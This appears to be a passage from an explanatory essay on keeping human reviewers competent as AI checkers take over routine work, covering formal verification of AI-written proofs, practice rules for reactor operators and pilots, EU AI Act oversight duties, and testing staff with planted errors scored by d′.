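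A proof checker has an advantage over an AI critic because persuasive writing doesn't affect its result. Someone who reads an AI's objection to an essay has to decide whether it is right, and may find a bad objection convincing.

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 widely available software libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) indicates the scale. No team of people could read that many lines, but they don't need to if the proof checker is reliable.

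According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries would exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of a particular kind of computer. It doesn't cover every way of using the libraries or show that the libraries give the right answers.

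People still have to decide what to prove. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and the AI proves that the program's output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would pass, because an empty list is in order. The person also needed to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Checking the proof would not reveal the missing requirement. To notice it, the person has to think critically about the claim itself.

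Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that does formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that choosing the right requirements and assumptions has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. Keles (2026) is also optimistic about the method in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Both posts support moving human effort from reading code to examining requirements, which are usually shorter. But people would still need enough expertise to notice missing requirements.

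Much of the work that AI critics comment on can't be formally verified. For example, whether the volunteers in a medical trial resemble the patients who will take the drug is an empirical question, and people would have to answer it before they could write down anything to prove. So although formal verification is a strong reply to worries about checking some software, it does little to address worries about judging essays, policies or most research.

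### Rules that require practice

Some industries don't leave practice to the employer. Gan and Gan describe American rules for people who supervise highly automated systems:

- **Nuclear reactor operators** must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short need 40 hours of supervised work before they can return. Operators also take an operating test every year.
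- **Airline pilots** must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

Such minimums protect practice even when an employer would save money by cutting it. But except for the annual test, they count activity rather than measure skill. Three take-offs and landings may do little for thinking skills, which pilots lost faster than hand-flying skills in Casner's simulator study. Editors could satisfy an equivalent rule, such as ten unaided reviews per quarter, by skimming ten easy manuscripts.

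Regulators also need to know whether the practice happens. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with the people who oversee AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and mentions the danger of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include some used in hiring and education.

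The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The dates now in force may differ from those adopted in 2024.

The two articles require competent overseers but, as Gan and Gan point out, don't specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. An organisation could appoint an excellent reviewer and install a better AI checker, and three years later the same reviewer could be much less capable. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight depends on time, information and the power to intervene as well as skill. Without these, overseers can be responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability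 to prevent it.

### Testing people with planted errors

An organisation can find out whether its staff could catch errors without the AI checker by turning it off and giving them work that contains known errors. Gan and Gan recommend using new cases that independent experts have already checked, and planting errors in some of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also planting errors in an agent's everyday output, and giving people who miss them a break, different work or retraining.

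The test also needs sound work, so that false alarms count against people. Gan and Gan score people with *d′*, a standard measure that does this:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors but also flags half of the sound work scores 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and flags only 5% of the sound work scores 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.16. The second reviewer is better at telling good work from bad, despite catching fewer errors.

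Testing the same people with and without the checker shows how much it helps them. Testing the checker alone then shows whether they use it well. If they perform much worse with the checker than their own skill and its accuracy would predict, they may be deferring to its mistakes, or the checker may mostly find errors they would have caught anyway. Repeating the checker's test on recent work could also reveal a decline in its performance before anyone announces a failure.

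These tests need to be large. With 100 flawed and 100 sound cases, an organisation could tell that a team catching half the errors is far below a 90% target, but it couldn't reliably detect the skill lost over a single period in Gan and Gan's illustration. Few editors have time to review 200 manuscripts for a test, so most organisations would have to combine results from several people or wait longer between tests.

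Planted errors also test only whether people can find the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring people's oversight is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the results to decide promotions, reviewers may learn to spot the planted errors instead of improving their judgement.

The same tests could show whether better checkers erode skill. Gan and Gan propose giving a checker to different teams in a random order and regularly testing everyone without it. Teams still waiting for the checker would be the comparison group that the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. Some teams, chosen at random, would also get extra training to find out whether it prevents any decline. If unaided performance stayed level while practice fell, the assumption that skill fades quickly would be wrong for that task, and the organisation could safely spend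 less on keeping people in practice.
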